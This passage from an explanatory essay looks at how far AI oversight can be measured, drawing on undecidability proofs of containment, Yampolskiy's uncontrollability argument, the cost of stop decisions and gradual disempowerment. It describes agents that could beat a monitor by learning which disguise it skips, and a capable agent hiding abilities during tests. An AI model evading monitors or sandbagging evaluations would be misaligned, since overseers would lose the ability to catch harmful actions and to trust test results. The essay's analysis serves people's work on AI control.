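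He then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. Each program checked what its gatekeeper would decide, then did the opposite. Seven of the eight gatekeepers were wrong every time. The eighth was right only because it ran each program for the full time allowed. A gatekeeper's excellent record on random programs was therefore no evidence of how it would perform against a program designed to beat it. However, these programs had an unusual advantage, because each contained a copy of its gatekeeper's code.

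The company can respond by planning for the worst its agents could do with a stated set of abilities, as in the game that defines sufficient authority. Cryptographers have done this since the 19th century by assuming an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key.

This approach can make it possible to state a catch rate again. Suppose an improved monitor recognises all ten disguises but has time to look for only nine in each payment. If it always skips the same one, an agent that learns which one can get every bad payment through. If it skips one at random each time, it has a 90% chance of catching each bad payment, whichever disguise the agent chooses. The 90% is now the monitor's worst-case catch rate rather than a summary of its past results.

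However, the figure holds only if the agent does not know which disguise the monitor will skip and no eleventh disguise exists. The company should state such conditions with the figure. Engineers can check some of them directly, for example by finding out who can read the monitor's settings. Conditions about the agent's abilities are harder to check, because a capable agent might hide an ability during tests.

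### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider an AI system far more intelligent than any person. Their argument comes from the theory of what computers can and can't work out:

1. To contain a superintelligence, someone has to work out in advance whether what it is about to do will harm people, and block it if so.
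2. A superintelligence can run any program that a computer can run.
3. No procedure can work out, for every program, whether it will harm people.
4. So no procedure can guarantee containment.

The proof of the third premise starts from Alan Turing's result, published in the 1930s, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a program could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, much like the programs that beat Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers.

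Now suppose someone had a perfect test for harm. They could take any program T and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so a perfect test for harm would also show whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always determine this, so a perfect test for harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks even numbers above two, one after another, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe. The program passed every test, up to a million steps.

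He also shows that the difficulty is lopsided. If a program is going to open the safe, anyone who watches long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. The rule that every customer must eventually get an answer is even harder to check, because watching can't show either that the program follows it or that the program breaks it. A customer who has had no answer may only need to wait longer.

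*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that change. In general, no procedure can decide whether a safety property will still hold after the change.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doesn't dispute the mathematics. It objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers only need to know about the particular programs they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

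Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that nobody could restrict a superintelligence in this way and still use it against epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that even an AI better than people at every ordinary task would not need to run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also want designers to build the guarantee into a system's architecture, including a constraint that ensures the system always stops, instead of trying to check an arbitrary model afterwards.

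CSER's answer is less reassuring for AI agents that write and run their own code, because such agents can run almost any program unless their owners restrict them. Restricting them means rejecting some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested every possible design of some very simple machines. The crudest safe rule, which rejects any design containing the forbidden operation, accepted 72% of the safe designs with three states but only 47% of those with five. More careful checks can do better. They reached a verdict on 98% of the 483,641 possible programs of up to four instructions, and every verdict was correct.

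The first premise can also be avoided in some cases. A company doesn't have to predict whether a program will attempt a forbidden payment if the payment system can block it. But "harming people" is not a single operation that a computer can recognise and block.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a test for harm might have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it is above zero. Their theorem rules out a perfect test but doesn't establish whether the best achievable error rate is one in ten or one in a billion. Anyone deciding how much power oversight needs would have to get that figure elsewhere.

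### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a wider case. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four types of control:

- Explicit: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit: it stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned: it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
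- Delegated: it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of the four provides both complete control and complete safety. He also offers a paradox against explicit control. An AI system ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey without disobeying.

His argument about the long term is stronger. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down a podcast interview with him into premises. In shortened form, they are:

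1. There is no second chance after an existential failure, so control of a superintelligence has to be permanent.
2. This is like creating the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. The system would also modify itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could verify it completely.
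5. Therefore nobody can guarantee permanent control.

The "Disobey!" paradox makes little practical difference. It shows that an AI system can't follow every conceivable order, but overseers don't need to give contradictory orders, and "stop" is not contradictory. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability as holding "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that results based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

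The longer argument is also about guarantees, and control without a guarantee can be very good or very bad. A 1% chance of failure each year makes failure within a century more likely than not, while a yearly chance of 0.01% adds up to only about 1% over the same period. Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake, which is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a proof. But showing that the yearly chance is as low as 0.01% would be very hard, because by the rule for clean trials it would take about 30,000 independent years without a failure.

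The first premise depends partly on a forecast. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures, and tests of today's systems can't settle either question.

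Yampolskiy's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any figure for permanent control of a system that can rewrite itself, but it gives little reason to doubt the company's margin for repairing records in the evening.

### Whether anyone would accept the cost of a stop

Suppose the company's directors learn there is a 30% chance its agents are leaking customer data. Stopping the agents for three days would cost $3.6 million, at $50,000 an hour. The directors have the power to stop them, but they may lose their bonuses or their jobs if the alarm turns out to be false.

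Nobody can calculate from past decisions how likely the directors are to order the stop, because such decisions are rare and the people and circumstances change. A drill doesn't settle it either, because the directors know they won't really lose $3.6 million. Governments are even harder to predict, since they would also have to consider voters, rival countries and every business that depends on the system. For example, nobody can tell from the proposed AI Kill Switch Act whether the secretary of Homeland Security would order a shutdown. *Position* (2026), which argues for making AI systems controllable, lists who may interrupt them among the new difficulties this would bring.

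Aircraft engineers have long dealt with handling qualities, which they can't measure directly. Cooper and Harper, who pioneered the use of pilot ratings, defined them as the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can perform the required tasks (quoted in Osborn-Hoff, Dennehy and Null, 2022, *NESC GN&C TDT Best Practices*).

On the Cooper–Harper scale, 1 is the best rating and 10 the worst. Engineers set a task and define adequate and desired performance beforehand. The pilot flies it, answers three questions in order, and then chooses an exact rating from short descriptions of performance and workload. The company could adapt the questions to a three-day stop:

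| Question for the pilot | Question about the stop | Rating if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | Does anyone have the right and the means to order it? | 10 |
| Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? | Would that person order it in time, on the evidence described? | 7 to 9 |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | Would they do so without first having to overcome pressure from colleagues or customers? | 4 to 6 |

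If all three answers are yes, the rating is between 1 and 3.

These ratings have no physical unit, and an aircraft rated 4 is not twice as hard to fly as one rated 2. But pilots rate the same task against the same descriptions, so engineers can compare their ratings with measured quantities. For example, a US military specification allows a response delay of 0.10 seconds for the best of three levels of handling qualities, 0.20 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Osborn-Hoff and colleagues note that later research found that the acceptable delay depends on the task, among other things.

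Pilots also rate an aircraft they have just flown, whereas the directors would have to predict their own behaviour and might flatter themselves. It would be better to have several outsiders watch a rehearsal, in which the directors receive the evidence bit by bit, and then rate it separately. The company should publish every rating, because an average can hide a serious concern. Ratings of 3, 4 and 9 average about 5, even though one rater thinks nobody would order the stop in time.

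The company can also rely less on its directors' willingness to order a stop by giving an outside trustee the right to order one. But the trustee might hesitate too, and the directors might be able to replace the trustee, so this improves the rating without making it a measurement.

### Control of a whole society

If control means setting and achieving goals, as Chin and colleagues define it, whether a society has control depends on who its people are and which goals they have. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply.

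Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on how this might happen slowly, through "gradual disempowerment". Businesses, governments and cultural institutions adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and each decision may be sensible by itself. But these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and attention. As they come to depend on AI instead, they have less reason to do what people want. Eventually people may be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

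In this scenario, no agent has to misbehave, so there is nothing obvious to stop. A company that gives up AI while its competitors keep using it may lose its customers to them. Even if 1,000 companies each have ample authority over their own agents, their margins don't add up to a margin for society.

It is also unclear how much control society needs. Chin and colleagues mention the view that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. A change that reduces one group's control may also increase another's.

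The most promising reply is to consider one goal at a time. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how disempowered people have become, and parts of this are testable. For example, a city could find out whether it could keep its shops stocked for a month without AI. An employer could also work out how hard it would be to take work back. If agents do a share s of the work and the staff has shrunk in proportion, each remaining person's workload after a stop would be

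1 / (1 − s) times the normal workload

If AI did 10% of the work and the staff had to take it over, they could probably manage, with about 11% more work each. At 50% their work would double, and at 90% it would increase tenfold. People could use such figures to notice growing dependence while they can still reverse it.

However, they don't combine into a single figure for society's control. Someone would have to decide how much a secure food supply counts compared with, for example, a say in government, and that would remain a political choice even with better measurement.

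### Four kinds of result

The table sorts the results by the kind of evidence each one allows.

| Kind of result | Examples | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Response times in drills; repairs per minute; time from a stop order to the last action | Conditions, number of trials and date |
| Only bounded | Largest possible payments in an hour; failure rate after a run of clean trials; success against an agent with stated abilities | The assumptions, and whatever enforces the limit |
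| Rated by judgement | Willingness to order an expensive stop; how complete the list of faults is | The scenario, the questions and every rating |
| No defensible number | Chance of permanent control over a self-modifying superintelligence; a society's overall control; the worst harm from a persuasive message | The reasons, and any narrower question that has an answer |

The company can sometimes get a better kind of result by changing the system, for example by restricting an agent's access until there is an upper limit on the losses it could cause.

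As with margins for day and night, the results should not go into one average. A 30% margin for repairs doesn't make up for a rating of 9 on willingness to stop the agents.

### Is a false number worse than none?

One argument for estimating a number even when the evidence is poor is that the company has to decide how many overseers to employ anyway. If nobody states a figure, the decision still implies one, but nobody can check it. The two teams' estimates of the required repair rate couldn't both be right, but the difference gave them something to investigate. A wrong number can also support the right choice, since both estimates imply that responding sooner reduces the authority required.

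The opposing worry is that people will act on a wrong number. Suppose the higher estimate is correct and the company's real margin is less than 1%. Managers who believe the lower estimate will think the margin is 30% and might add 20% more agents. If the required authority grows in proportion, the real margin falls to −16%. Without the false figure, the managers might have left the system as it was.

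Even a correct number can mislead people who forget the conditions it assumes. For example, an aircraft's published minimum control speed after an engine failure assumes some bank toward the working engine, so a pilot who keeps the wings level can lose control above that speed.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when people can find an error before it does serious harm. If the company underestimates its response time, the next drill will probably reveal the mistake, so a rough figure is better than none. Nobody can correct an estimate of permanent control over a superintelligence this way. Yampolskiy quotes Baumann, who put the chance of successfully aligning advanced AI at about 90%, then lowered it to 80% after considering other people's views. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to estimate his chance of building a safe AI because the result would be "wildly unstable". An estimate like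 Baumann's can show what someone believes, but a regulator should not treat it as a measurement of reliability.

People can often make a decision without choosing an exact probability, because the rule for when a stop is worthwhile only requires them to know whether the probability is above a threshold. If three more days of leaks would cost the company $40 million, a $3.6 million stop is worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above 9%. Directors whose advisers give estimates between 20% and 60% can order the stop without settling on one. If the estimates run from 5% to 20%, the directors can't decide from the calculation alone, and averaging the estimates to 12% would hide the fact that they fall on both sides of the threshold.
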